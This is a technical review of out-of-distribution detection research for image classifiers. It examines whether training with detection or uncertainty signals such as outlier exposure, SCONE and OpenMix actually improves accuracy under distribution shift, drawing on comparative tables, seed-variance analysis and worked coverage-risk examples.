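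$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(f(x),y\big)+\frac{\lambda}{4}\sum_{r}\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(q(R_r(x)),r\big)$$

where R_r rotates the image by r degrees, q is a separate output that predicts the rotation, and λ is 0.5. The loss has the same form as outlier exposure, with a second term added to classification, but it uses no outliers and no detection score.

Average accuracy on damaged CIFAR-10 images rose from 72.3% to 76.9%, while accuracy on ordinary images rose only from 94.7% to 95.5%. The gain was 11.4 points under glass blur and 11.6 under Gaussian noise, and accuracy fell slightly only under JPEG compression. Hendrycks and colleagues also report much better detection of unknown classes that resemble the known ones. They argue that texture is not enough to tell which way up a zebra is, so the network has to learn about shape. With some outlier sets, by contrast, the network seems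 able to tell outliers from known images by fine texture. The comparison is flawed, though, because the rotation-trained network processed four rotated copies of each image and so did more computation per step than the plain one.

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) made a similar case for pre-training in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. In 2022, PixMix and Plex also aimed to improve several kinds of reliability at once. PixMix mixes training images with dreamlike pictures, and Plex extends large pre-trained models.

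Changing the starting model can have a much larger effect than joint training has had so far. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) compares pre-trained networks on the four styles of PACS. Accuracy on the unseen style was 82.83% with ResNet-50 and 92.60% with ConvNeXt-small, a newer design, while accuracy on the familiar styles differed by only about a point. SCONE's average gain over plain training on PACS was 0.7 points.

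Stronger pre-trained models also tend to detect better. In tests by Li and colleagues, the softmax score's FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD was 77.4% with ResNet-50 and 56.2% with ViT-G/14. They concede that pre-training on varied data "softens the misspecification", but some of the improvement may come from overlap between the pre-training and test data. In another of their experiments, several of the 54 models were pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the collection that ImageNet-OOD comes from, so their training data already included the "unknown" images. Detection jumped for those models, while accuracy on known classes barely changed.

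Ordinary augmentation can have a similar effect. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) trained the same CIFAR-10 network with different augmentations and no outliers. The table gives the AUROC of the energy score.

| Augmentation | Ordinary accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.64% | 81.10% | 80.10% |
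| Shifting, scaling and rotating | 94.76% | 89.81% | 91.97% |
| Cropping and padding | 94.01% | 88.81% | 93.45% |
| Mixup | 89.41% | 70.73% | 29.08% |

The first two augmentations improved both accuracy and detection. Mixup improved accuracy by nearly six points but worsened detection so much that the energy score ranked most house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images. Mariani and colleagues changed one training choice at a time and found that accuracy and detection mostly rose together, again with mixup as an exception. Better features are therefore a plausible common cause of joint gains, but a training method that improves classification does not always produce features that are useful for detection.

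### One architecture and 56 recipes

The best evidence comes from Krumpl and colleagues, because they held the architecture and training data fixed. They ran 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, trained on ImageNet with different recipes, using eight sets of unknown images. None of the recipes aimed to improve detection; they included augmentation (such as PixMix), contrastive pre-training, adversarial training, and longer or more elaborate schedules.

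Average detection performance first rose with accuracy and then stayed roughly flat. Up to 76.19% accuracy, the level reached by the original ResNet-50 recipe, the rank correlation between ordinary accuracy and AUROC was 0.38. Above that level, it was −0.082. Krumpl and colleagues describe the second part as a fall, and both correlations are statistically significant. But with thousands of combinations of network, detector and test set, even a tiny correlation would be significant.

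Detectors also varied widely around the average. SCALE and ReAct, which adjust the network's activations before computing a score, got clearly worse with the most accurate networks, while GRAM hardly changed. The combination of recipe and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. The kind of unknown image explained 34%. Krumpl and colleagues think many detectors are tuned to the original recipe because their inventors tested them with it.

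Most of the networks below 76.19%, where the trend rises, had adversarial training, which lowers ordinary accuracy and also narrows the gaps between logits. The correlation in that range may mostly reflect the harm this one kind of training does to both.

Fifty-six training recipes produced large changes in detection without a detection score in the loss, so an improvement in detection does not prove that a score caused it. The more accurate networks were not generally better detectors, so better representations can't explain every joint gain either. The main results also omit accuracy under distribution shift, which is needed to fully test whether better representations cause both gains.

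### How much depends on the random seed

The same training recipe gives different results from run to run because the random seed sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. Szyc and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network from ten seeds and changed nothing else. Accuracy across the ten networks had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. The table shows the gap between their best and worst AUROC.

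| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 50.0 points | 24.1 points |
| Mahalanobis | 23.0 points | 21.5 points |
| Energy | 4.8 points | 1.3 points |
| Softmax | 3.3 points | 1.3 points |

With nearest neighbours, the same detector could be the best or the worst of the seven they tested, depending on the seed. They suggest that accuracy depends only on the boundaries between classes, which are similar across seeds, while feature scores depend on the shape of each class in a space with about 2,000 dimensions. Logit scores were steadier here, but they are not always steady. On news articles, a text classifier had nearly constant accuracy over eight seeds, while its softmax AUROC varied by 35.7 points.

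The problem also occurs on large datasets. Fang and colleagues trained five networks on ImageNet with accuracies between 74.25% and 74.46%. With RankFeat, a feature-based detector, their FPR95 ranged from 46.58% to 84.70%. When a comparison uses only a few runs, a method can therefore come first by chance. *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) estimates how often each method would come first if researchers repeated a typical experiment with five random trials. On Tiny ImageNet, by one measure, every method, including the simple softmax baseline, had more than a 15% chance of coming first.

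Chance does not explain the largest detection gains. In the additional results from Szyc and colleagues, the energy score's FPR95 on house numbers varied by 10.7 points between seeds. Decoupled uncertainty learning cut the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 by much more than that, from 32.45% to 5.89%. On ImageNet-200, the same method only cut it from 51.94% to 49.14%, which chance could easily explain.

Accuracy on shifted data also varies more across seeds than ordinary accuracy. On PACS, the standard deviation of ResNet-50's accuracy over three seeds was 1.32 points on the unseen style and 0.19 on the familiar ones. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) also reports significant variation in accuracy on damaged images among 100 CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their seeds.

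### An experiment that would isolate the signal

To show that the score causes a gain, a researcher would need to compare networks that differ only in whether they train with the score term. The networks would share the same labelled images, extra images, augmentations and number of training steps. Those trained without the term would still process the extra images, because images passing through the normalisation layers can affect a network even when no loss applies to them.

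A third group would keep the term but shuffle the scores among the inputs. In UniEnt, for example, the score determines which unlabelled inputs the network should become more certain about. Shuffling would select the same number of inputs, but at random. The network would still train with the same kind of extra penalty, but without information about which inputs are unfamiliar.

Suppose ordinary training gives a shifted accuracy of 75%. Adding the extra images and training steps raises it to 79%, adding the shuffled term to 80%, and adding the real term to 82%. Then only two of the seven points come from the information in the score. (The numbers are invented.)

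Outlier exposure is harder to test by shuffling targets. Every outlier has the same target, so shuffling among outliers changes nothing. Shuffling between outliers and labelled images would train the network to be uncertain about known classes, which would probably lower accuracy by itself. Outperforming that control would be weak evidence, so the comparison with the group trained without any score term is essential.

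The experiment would also need enough seeds to detect small gains. Decoupled uncertainty learning gained 0.66 points on noisy CIFAR-10 images with ImageNet-RC as outliers. Given the spread between runs, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size would require about a dozen networks in each group, and Zhang and colleagues had five. A one-point difference on PACS with ResNet-50 would require closer to 28.

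For data selection, Weiss and Tonella used nearly this design. Their baseline was random selection, which is the same as selecting by shuffled scores, and they repeated it with 100 networks. Selecting by the real scores raised accuracy on their corrupted test sets by 0.4 to 1.4 points more, so the information in the score does improve accuracy in this use. However, the gain relied on human labels, and they did not test whether detection also improved.

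Tent reports part of the comparison for adaptation. It compares results using the new means and standard deviations with and without entropy minimisation, which added 3.0 points of accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10. It includes no shuffled control.

For losses on outliers, the experiment in which Zhang and colleagues varied the penalty's weight comes closest to testing this. With both losses, the error on noisy images was lowest when the weight was at or very near zero, so neither result suggests that the penalty improves accuracy on shifted data. Li and colleagues' test of outlier exposure cannot separate the effect of the penalty from that of the extra images, because the plain network was not trained on those images.

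SCONE and WOODS train on the same wild data and both use the energy score, so comparing them isolates the effect of the margin but not of the energy score. The missing comparison is with a network that learns from the same unlabelled images in another way, such as by predicting their rotation. Such a network might do well, because rotation prediction gained 11.6 points under Gaussian noise without training on noisy images, while SCONE gained 9.6 by training on them, although the two experiments had different baselines.

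## Whether the findings hold on large datasets and natural shifts

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from small images that researchers corrupted with software, for example by adding Gaussian noise. These covariate shifts are easy to repeat and adjust, but a network in use is more likely to encounter natural shifts, such as a new camera, hospital or country, or a drawing in place of a photograph. The main studies used the following shifts.

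| Study | Artificial damage | Natural shift |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled uncertainty learning | Noise and 15 types of damage | None |
| SCONE, by Bai and colleagues | Noise and 19 types of damage | Paintings, cartoons and sketches (PACS) |
| Outlier exposure, by Li and colleagues | 15 types of damage | Other photo collections |
| Conformal training, by Einbinder and colleagues | Partly erased images | None |
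| Data selection | Corrupted images and text | Newer Android apps, other collections |
| Tent | 15 types of damage | Other digits, repeated data collection |

Detection training had its largest effects under artificial noise, with a loss of almost 15 points for outlier exposure and a gain of 9.6 for SCONE.

Natural shifts can be just as damaging. The task in the Camelyon17 dataset is to decide whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes a training set of 302,436 patches from three hospitals and a shifted test set of 85,054 patches from another hospital. With plain training, *WILDS* (2020) reports an accuracy of 93.2% at the training hospitals and 70.3% at the new one. Accuracy at the new hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs, so a few runs would be too few to detect most of the effects discussed so far.

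### From software damage to a real camera

A method that helps with image corruptions simulated in software may not help with those a real camera produces. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with the lights on and off. They also varied the camera's light sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 images.

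They then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on different kinds of images. The table gives its accuracy on ordinary images, on ImageNet-C (ImageNet photographs degraded by software) and on ImageNet-ES.

| Fine-tuning | Ordinary | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| The same with digital augmentation | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| The same with camera photographs | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
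| All of these | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Digital augmentation raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 6.4 points but did not improve it on the camera photographs. Training on camera photographs raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES by 6.2 points. As with SCONE, the large gains came from training on the kind of shift used in the test.

The failure of digital augmentation may be specific to this fine-tuning experiment. In another comparison, a ResNet-50 with similar augmentations and a larger pre-training set was 11.2 points more accurate than a plain ResNet-50 across the manual camera settings. ImageNet-ES is also not fully natural, since Baek and colleagues photographed a screen rather than real objects. None of these networks was trained with a detection score, so the experiment tests the benchmarks, not the claim that such training improves robustness. Still, it is a reason not to assume that SCONE's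 gain on noise, or the loss with outlier exposure, would carry over to a real camera.

### Outlier exposure at a larger scale

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, tested whether outlier exposure still improves detection on large datasets. They first tested a small network on CIFAR-10, using its largest logit as the detection score. Outlier exposure raised the average AUROC over six sets of unknown images from 94.38% to 98.58%, but lowered classification accuracy from 95.45% to 94.16%.

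For the large-scale test, they separated the two kinds of shift. The unknown classes came from a benchmark that groups them as easy or hard by how closely they resemble the known classes. For covariate shift, they used ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, the latter a set of paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes. They trained ResNet-50 networks with outliers from either Places, a collection of scenes, or YFCC15M, a collection of web photographs. The table gives AUROC, averaged over five runs.

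| Images to flag | No outliers | Places | YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 67.92% | 61.77% | 64.12% |
| ImageNet-R | 86.71% | 80.53% | 82.01% |
| Unknown ImageNet classes, easy | 80.28% | 82.42% | 79.37% |
| Unknown ImageNet classes, hard | 75.05% | 75.58% | 72.55% |
| Unknown bird species, easy | 88.29% | 79.16% | 75.19% |
| Unknown bird species, hard | 79.33% | 73.83% | 70.28% |
| Average of eight unknown-class tests | 84.05% | 81.03% | 74.20% |

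(The average also covers unknown cars and aircraft. The paper prints 80.81% and 71.12% for the last two averages, which do not match its own rows.)

Places helped slightly with the unknown ImageNet classes, but both outlier sets made detection worse on average. The first two rows are harder to interpret because the network scores higher on them by flagging known classes. A lower AUROC there could mean that the network has become more tolerant of shifted images, or just that its score has become less informative. Accuracy on those images would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison does not include it. The results therefore show that the benefit to detection did not extend to large datasets, but they do not show how robustness changed.

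Wang, Vaze and Han attribute the failure to the distance between the training outliers and the test outliers. For each test outlier, they averaged the distances to its K nearest training outliers in the network's feature space, then averaged the results over the whole test set. Detection was worse when this distance was greater, and they found the same pattern with a second distance measure.

The training outliers for CIFAR-10 were 300,000 random web images, which overlapped heavily with the test outliers and often included the closest matches to test images of textures and scenes. When Wang, Vaze and Han replaced them with YFCC15M, the CIFAR-10 network detected the test outliers less well. This supports their explanation, because the known classes stayed the same. It also suggests that part of the success on small benchmarks came from training on images much like those in the test. This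 is difficult to do with large datasets, because a network cannot learn what an unfamiliar species of bird looks like from images of scenes.

The ImageNet-200 results from Zhang and colleagues fit this account, since outlier exposure improved detection only slightly. It also barely reduced accuracy on noisy images, so both the benefit and the harm may be smaller at larger scale.

### Known classes that look unfamiliar

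Standard detection tests leave out covariate-shifted images, which show known classes under new conditions, such as a car in the snow. A detector can therefore do well by rejecting anything that looks different. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) added these images to the test and counted them as in-distribution.

One of their benchmarks uses a network trained on handwritten digits, with house numbers and digits from another handwritten collection as the shifted images. The table gives the softmax score's FPR95 with and without the shifted images.

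| Unknown images | Without shifted digits | With shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 2.54% | 99.90% |
| Letters | 43.09% | 99.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.05% | 98.01% |
| Scenes | 9.92% | 98.68% |

Both tests used the same kind of network, but the second required a lower threshold. Shifted digits make up 78% of the images the detector should accept, so accepting 95% of these images requires accepting at least 93.6% of the shifted digits. A threshold low enough to do that also accepts almost all the clothing. At the original, stricter threshold, the detector would reject many of the house numbers.

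The standard version of this test is also easy to pass without recognising any digits. Yang, Zhou and Liu built a score from the means and standard deviations of the network's first-layer activations, statistics that mostly capture an image's style. Its FPR95 was 0.78% on letters and 0.00% on clothing, CIFAR-10 and scenes. High detection scores on such a benchmark are therefore no evidence that a network has learned useful features for classifying unfamiliar digits.

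Their proposed score, SEM, tries to remove this dependence on style:

$$\mathrm{SEM}(x)=\log p(x)-\log p(x_n)$$

Here p(x) is the estimated density of the network's final features, and p(x_n) is the estimated density of the style statistics. If a snowy car's features are ten times rarer than an ordinary car's only because its style is ten times rarer, the two differences cancel and both cars get the same score. This relies on the assumption that content and style vary independently.

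Yang, Zhou and Liu also fine-tuned the network with a detection signal, which made the style statistics of ordinary images more compact and pushed those of artificial outliers away. On unknown images that resembled the digits, the average AUROC rose from 83.03% to 88.47%. Fine-tuning with the classification loss alone reached 86.55%, so the added signal accounts for about a third of the gain. They report no classification accuracy for either version.

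Another of their benchmarks has a natural shift. The network learns to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one Spanish image bank, and the shifted X-rays come from two other sources. When the task was to separate chest X-rays from CT scans, the softmax score had an AUROC of 11.31%, so it usually ranked the CT scans as more familiar than the X-rays. SEM reached 99.51% on this task, but only 52.50%, barely better than chance, when CIFAR-10 photographs replaced the CT scans. The 375 shifted X-rays all show infected patients, so testing on them could not show whether a network had started to diagnose everyone as infected.

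The difficulty persists at larger scale. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compares nearly 40 methods on the full ImageNet and finds that all current approaches struggle with the full-spectrum test. Data augmentation helped on both the standard and full-spectrum tests. This fits the idea that better features can improve both robustness and reliability without a detection score.

*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests methods that adjust a trained network's activations to improve detection. The adjustment can change the predicted class, so these methods could affect robustness without retraining. On average, they left accuracy on damaged CIFAR-10 images about the same. One version improved accuracy on images with changed contrast but reduced it under other kinds of damage.

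### How detectors react to each kind of shift

Many sets of "unknown" images differ from the training data in style as well as class, which makes it hard to tell which difference a detector is responding to. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built a test set to avoid this problem. They took images from the larger collection that ImageNet came from, so the style is nearly the same. They removed classes that overlap with the known ones and spent 20 hours selecting classes that a person could distinguish from those known classes. This left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

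They then measured how well detectors separate these unknown classes from several kinds of known-class images, averaging the AUROC over 13 networks. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of ImageNet classes.

| Score | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 43.6% | 37.8% | 30.7% |
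| Nearest neighbours | 59.3% | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

Most of the figures for shifted images are below 50%, so the detectors usually scored a shifted image of a known class as stranger than an image of an unknown class. The nearest-neighbour detector scored a sketch of a known object as stranger than a photograph of an unknown one in about three out of four pairs.

Low scores are appropriate for some of the sketches, because the network misclassifies them. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky counted misclassified images as ones to reject, the softmax AUROC on sketches rose from 46.4% to 76.8%. But misclassification doesn't explain all the low scores. After they zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the network still recognised it with 98% confidence, but the share of unknown images that the energy score ranked below it fell from 99% to 83.7%. With ViM, a score that combines features and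 logits, the share fell to 61.6%.

They also applied detectors to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing about which images are familiar. The detectors still flagged blurry images and accepted noisy ones. Part of a detector's response to a shift can therefore come from the image's basic statistics and the network's structure rather than the training data.

Baek and colleagues found that ViM made the opposite mistake on the camera photographs in ImageNet-ES, accepting many that were misclassified. Its scores rose sharply at the camera settings where accuracy was close to zero, whereas the older softmax score followed accuracy more closely. ViM was the best of five detectors on unknown classes but among the worst on ImageNet-ES, where the task was to accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones. A training loss built on ViM could therefore teach a network to give low confidence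 to a zoomed-in ostrich that it classifies correctly and high confidence to a badly exposed photograph that it misclassifies.

Researchers also disagree on how a detector should treat natural shifts. On Camelyon17, *Know Your Space* (2022) treats one hospital's images as outliers to flag, whereas *WILDS* tests whether a classifier can correctly label images from a new hospital. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also argues for detecting covariate shifts, because networks can be unreliable on them. A network achieves a high AUROC on the Camelyon17 outlier test by separating the hospitals, but a robust classifier should depend as little as possible on which hospital an image came from.

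### Training with a signal and testing on natural shifts

Testing the claim requires studies that train with a detection or uncertainty signal and report accuracy on natural shifts. Five searches of the arXiv preprint server covered WILDS (including Camelyon17 and the wildlife-camera dataset iWildCam), the ImageNet variants, fine-tuning of CLIP, driving scenes, and joint training since 2025. They found only a few such studies, and none that trained with an out-of-distribution score and reported accuracy on Camelyon17 or iWildCam. The searches did not cover medical databases or the wider web, so others may exist.

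Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind UniEnt, studied driving scenes in *Generalize or Detect?*, the closest study to the example of the car and the deer. They used networks that label every pixel of an image. They found that training only for detection made networks too uncertain about known objects with an unfamiliar appearance, such as cars in unusual colours, while training only for new conditions often made networks miss unknown objects.

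Their method uses an image generator to redraw each training scene in a different place, at a different time of day or in different weather, with an unknown object added. Because the generator works from a map of labels, the correct label of every known pixel stays available. For a pixel of an unknown object o, an ordinary known pixel i and a known pixel c from the redrawn scene, the loss on the uncertainty score u is

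$$\max(0,\lambda_1-(u_o-u_i))+\max(0,\lambda_2-(u_o-u_c))+\max(0,\lambda_3+(u_c-u_i))$$

The first two terms of the loss require the unknown object to be more uncertain than either known pixel. The third discourages the redrawn pixel from being more uncertain than the original. Suppose the uncertainty scores are −2 for a deer, −5 for a car in sunshine and −3 for the same car in snow, with margins of 3, 3 and 0. The first term is zero and the other two are 2 each. Lowering the snowy car's score to −5 brings the whole loss to zero without changing the deer's score. Outlier exposure has no term that discourages this extra uncertainty about the snowy car.

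Gao and colleagues first train only the uncertainty score, then fine-tune the whole network with this loss and the usual labelling loss. They report the best results to date on both tasks across several driving benchmarks. But the network also learns from the correct labels of the redrawn scenes, which could improve accuracy under shift even without the uncertainty loss.

*CRoFT* makes the more direct claim that the detection loss itself improves accuracy under shift. Its loss is the squared size of the energy's gradient with respect to the trainable weights θ:

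$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\nabla_{\theta}E(x_i)\rVert^2$$

A small gradient means that small changes in the weights barely affect the energy of the training images. The paper argues that this makes the curvature of the classification loss similar across image styles, which other researchers had linked to better accuracy on new styles. But a small gradient doesn't guarantee a low energy, because the gradient is also zero at a maximum. The paper's bound on the error under shift also includes the distance between the training and test distributions. The loss doesn't reduce this distance, so the bound may be too loose to be useful when the shift is large.

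The best results on WILDS come from a calibration signal rather than a detection score. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) introduces CLOvE, which trains a classifier to be well calibrated in each of several training domains, such as hospitals. CLOvE beat the strongest alternative by 2.8 points on Camelyon17's unseen hospital. On FMoW, a satellite image dataset, it gained 7 points in the worst unseen region. If CLOvE's Camelyon17 results varied between runs as much as those of plain training, reliably detecting a 2.8-point difference would take about 80 networks for each method.

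The table combines these results with the earlier ones on natural shifts. Changes are in percentage points, and a dash means the available comparison includes no plain-training figure.

| Method | Shift | Plain accuracy | Change in shifted accuracy | Change in detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure (Li and colleagues) | Other photo collections, with CIFAR-10-C | – | Over 10 lower | Better on most sets |
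| SCONE (Bai and colleagues) | Four styles of image | 85.7% | +0.7 | Not reported |
| SODIUM | New styles and collections | – | "Comparable" to methods built for new styles | Better |
| *CRoFT* | New styles | – | "Comparable or even better" | FPR95 up to 25.3% lower |
| Gao and colleagues | New driving conditions | – | Better, by their account | Better, by their account |
| CLOvE | New hospital | 70.3% in *WILDS* | +2.8 over the best alternative | Not reported |
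| CLOvE | New regions | – | +7 over the best alternative | Not reported |
| Tent | House numbers to handwritten digits | 81.8% | +8.2 | Not reported |
| Tent | Handwritten digits to house numbers | 28.7% | −8.5 | Not reported |

Detection gains do not predict accuracy gains in these results. Only four rows report both. Detection improved in all four, but accuracy fell sharply in one and stayed about level or rose in the other three. Four rows are too few for a meaningful correlation, and three of them rely on claims by the methods' own inventors.

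The methods also differ in their training data. SODIUM, *CRoFT* and the driving method create shifted versions of known classes and train the network to treat them as known. Outlier exposure uses only ordinary images and outliers, so it doesn't train the network to recognize an unfamiliar-looking car as a car. This difference explains the pattern at least as well as the detection score does, since all four methods use some form of outlier or energy loss.

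## Whether rejecting inputs counts as better performance

Shifted accuracy is computed from the network's labels for all images, including those its detector rejects. In deployment, only labels for images the detector accepts can cause harm, so a system can make fewer harmful errors even if its classifier doesn't improve.

### Coverage and risk

Selective classification is the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. In the formulation used in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022), the classifier gives a label only if its confidence score reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers.

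Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly, and the system rejects the 20 it is least confident about. If these include 8 of the 10 mistakes, coverage is 80% and risk falls from 10% to 2.5% (2 errors in 80 answers). The classifier hasn't changed, and the system has also rejected 12 images that the classifier labeled correctly.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC, a measure that averages the risk over all thresholds. Suppose five predictions, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Accepting them one at a time gives risks of 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which average 0.20. If the third and fourth predictions trade places, the average falls to 0.13, although the classifier still makes two mistakes. If the classifier instead gets the third prediction right, the average falls to 0.04.

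A lower AURC can therefore come from a better classifier or from a better ranking of the same answers. Having both in one number is useful for someone choosing a system. On CIFAR-100, Jaeger and colleagues compared ConfidNet, which trains an extra output to estimate confidence, with a method that averages 50 predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off. ConfidNet ranked its own answers better, but the averaging method made fewer mistakes and had the lower AURC (0.067 against 0.073). A lower AURC alone therefore doesn't show that robustness improved, and the paper must also report accuracy.

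### Two systems and a thousand inputs

The CIFAR-10 results of Zhang and colleagues let us compare two systems in this way. Suppose each system receives 1,000 inputs: 600 ordinary images, 300 noisy images of known classes and 100 images of unknown classes. Suppose also that each detector accepts 95% of the known-class images, whether or not the network labels them correctly.

The plain network then accepts 570 ordinary images and labels 548 of them correctly. It accepts 285 noisy images and labels 249 correctly. It also accepts 42 of the unknown images, all of which count as errors. The total is 797 correct answers and 100 wrong ones.

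Entropy regularisation with ImageNet-RC accepts only 7 of the unknown images but mislabels many more of the noisy images, giving 754 correct answers and 107 wrong ones. Detection training removes about 35 errors on unknown images but adds about 43 on known classes. With the same 900 known-class inputs, it makes fewer errors on accepted inputs only when there are more than about 120 unknown images.

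The same arithmetic gives the other rows below. (Rounding puts some rows one away from 1,000.)

| Training and score | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, softmax | 797 | 100 | 103 |
| Entropy regularisation, ImageNet-RC | 754 | 107 | 138 |
| Entropy regularisation, TIN-597 | 776 | 90 | 133 |
| Plain, energy | 797 | 91 | 113 |
| Decoupled uncertainty learning, ImageNet-RC | 798 | 63 | 139 |

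With TIN-597 as the outliers, entropy regularisation makes ten fewer errors than the plain network, even though its classifier is nearly seven points worse on noisy images. This is only weak support for detection training, because switching the plain network from the softmax score to the energy score removes almost as many errors, keeps 20 more correct answers and needs no retraining.

### Why the 95% assumption is wrong

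A threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images usually accepts a smaller share of shifted ones. In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao set such a threshold on the softmax score of an ImageNet network. It accepted 93.9% of the images in ImageNetV2, where the shift is mild, but only 65.7% of sketches. They also found that the network's mistakes on ordinary images usually had lower scores than its correct answers, so the rejected 5% should contain more than 5% of the mistakes.

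For both reasons, the example overstates how many wrong answers get through. It also overstates how many answers on noisy images are correct, because a real detector would reject more of those images.

The distortion is probably larger for the network trained with outliers, if that training lowers its confidence on noisy images as Zhang and colleagues argue. Suppose the ImageNet-RC network accepted only 70% of the noisy images, again regardless of whether it labelled them correctly. It would give 87 wrong answers, fewer than the plain network's 100, but only 700 correct ones. The example therefore understates the benefit of detection training if only errors matter, and overstates it if lost answers matter as well.

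### Rejecting what this model gets wrong

Averly and Chao propose that whether to reject an input should depend on the model. The detector should accept an input if the classifier labels it correctly and reject it otherwise. It should therefore accept a car in snow only if the network recognises the car. It should always reject a deer, and it should also reject an ordinary photograph that the network gets wrong.

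Researchers have long disagreed over whether detectors should flag covariate shift at all. Averly and Chao use ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions, to show why no single answer works for every network. A standard ResNet-50 labelled 36.2% of these images correctly, and a version trained with CLIP labelled 60.6% correctly. Accepting all the images would let through many errors, while rejecting them all would discard many correct answers. At the usual threshold, the standard network accepted 71.6% of the images and the CLIP network accepted 92.3%. Counting every rendition as an outlier would therefore make the more robust network look like the worse detector.

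Averly and Chao also report that the more accurate a classifier is on shifted images, the better a detector can pick out its correct answers. They measure this with the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the detector accepts. Part of this trend comes from the classifier's accuracy alone, because a detector that accepted every image in ImageNet-R would have an F1 score of 0.53 with the standard network and 0.75 with the more accurate CLIP one.

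Wang, Vaze and Han build a similar idea into a single measure, Outlier-Aware Accuracy. At a given threshold it is

$$\mathrm{OAA}=\frac{\text{accepted and correctly labelled}+\text{outliers rejected and wrongly labelled}}{\text{all test inputs}}$$

Outliers here include covariate-shifted images, and rejecting one counts in the system's favour only if the classifier would have mislabelled it. In the worked example, the plain network accepts 797 images that it classifies correctly, and rejects 58 unknown images and about 2 noisy images that it would have got wrong, which gives 85.7%. Entropy regularisation with ImageNet-RC gets 85.2%. The scores are close because the measure gives equal credit for rejecting a deer and recognising a car.

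Wang, Vaze and Han average the measure over all thresholds. With the softmax score, the average was 0.661 for plain training and 0.623 for outlier exposure with YFCC15M, and plain training also had the higher average with every other score they tried. This counts against outlier exposure even when the system is judged as a whole. But the average includes thresholds that nobody would use, such as ones that reject nearly every input.

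Neither proposal measures robustness. Suppose a network labels all 600 ordinary images correctly and all 300 shifted ones wrongly, and its detector rejects the shifted images along with the 100 unknown ones. The system is perfect by both standards, although its accuracy on shifted images is zero. The more accuracy a network loses under shift, the more inputs its detector is right to reject. Such a system may still be safe to use, but its classifier is not robust.

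### Whether outlier training helps a network spot its own mistakes

Training with outliers could reduce harmful errors, even where it didn't improve accuracy, if it made a network less confident in its mistakes on known classes. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *OpenMix* and found the opposite. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without outlier exposure, after removing outliers that belonged to the known classes. Outlier exposure worsened the average result for every network, on both datasets and by all three measures.

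The size of the harm varies with the metric and the dataset. On CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet, a threshold that accepted 95% of correct answers let through 30.15% of the mistakes after plain training and 38.78% after outlier exposure. Yet the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones fell only from 93.14% to 93.09%, so most of the harm was near that threshold. On CIFAR-100 the AUROC fell more, from 88.50% to 86.36%.

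Their explanation is based on the same compact class boundaries that help the network reject unknown inputs. Outlier exposure packs the features of each class more tightly, relative to the distances between classes. If the network mistakes a truck for a car, the truck's features already lie among those of cars, and a tighter cluster makes them harder to tell apart. Outlier exposure also lowered the network's confidence in correct answers, bringing it closer to its confidence in wrong ones.

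Zhu and colleagues use outliers differently. Their method, OpenMix, adds a "reject" class and trains on blends of known images and outliers. A blend that is 60% car and 40% outlier gets a target of 0.6 for "car" and 0.4 for "reject", so the network learns to recognize uncertain examples of a car. At test time they ignore the extra class and use the largest probability among the known ones. The table gives results for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with thresholds set at 95% acceptance.

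| Training | Own mistakes accepted | Unknown-class images accepted | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30.15% | 40.83% | 95.91% |
| Outlier exposure | 38.78% | 3.49% | – |
| OpenMix | 22.08% | 16.86% | 97.16% |

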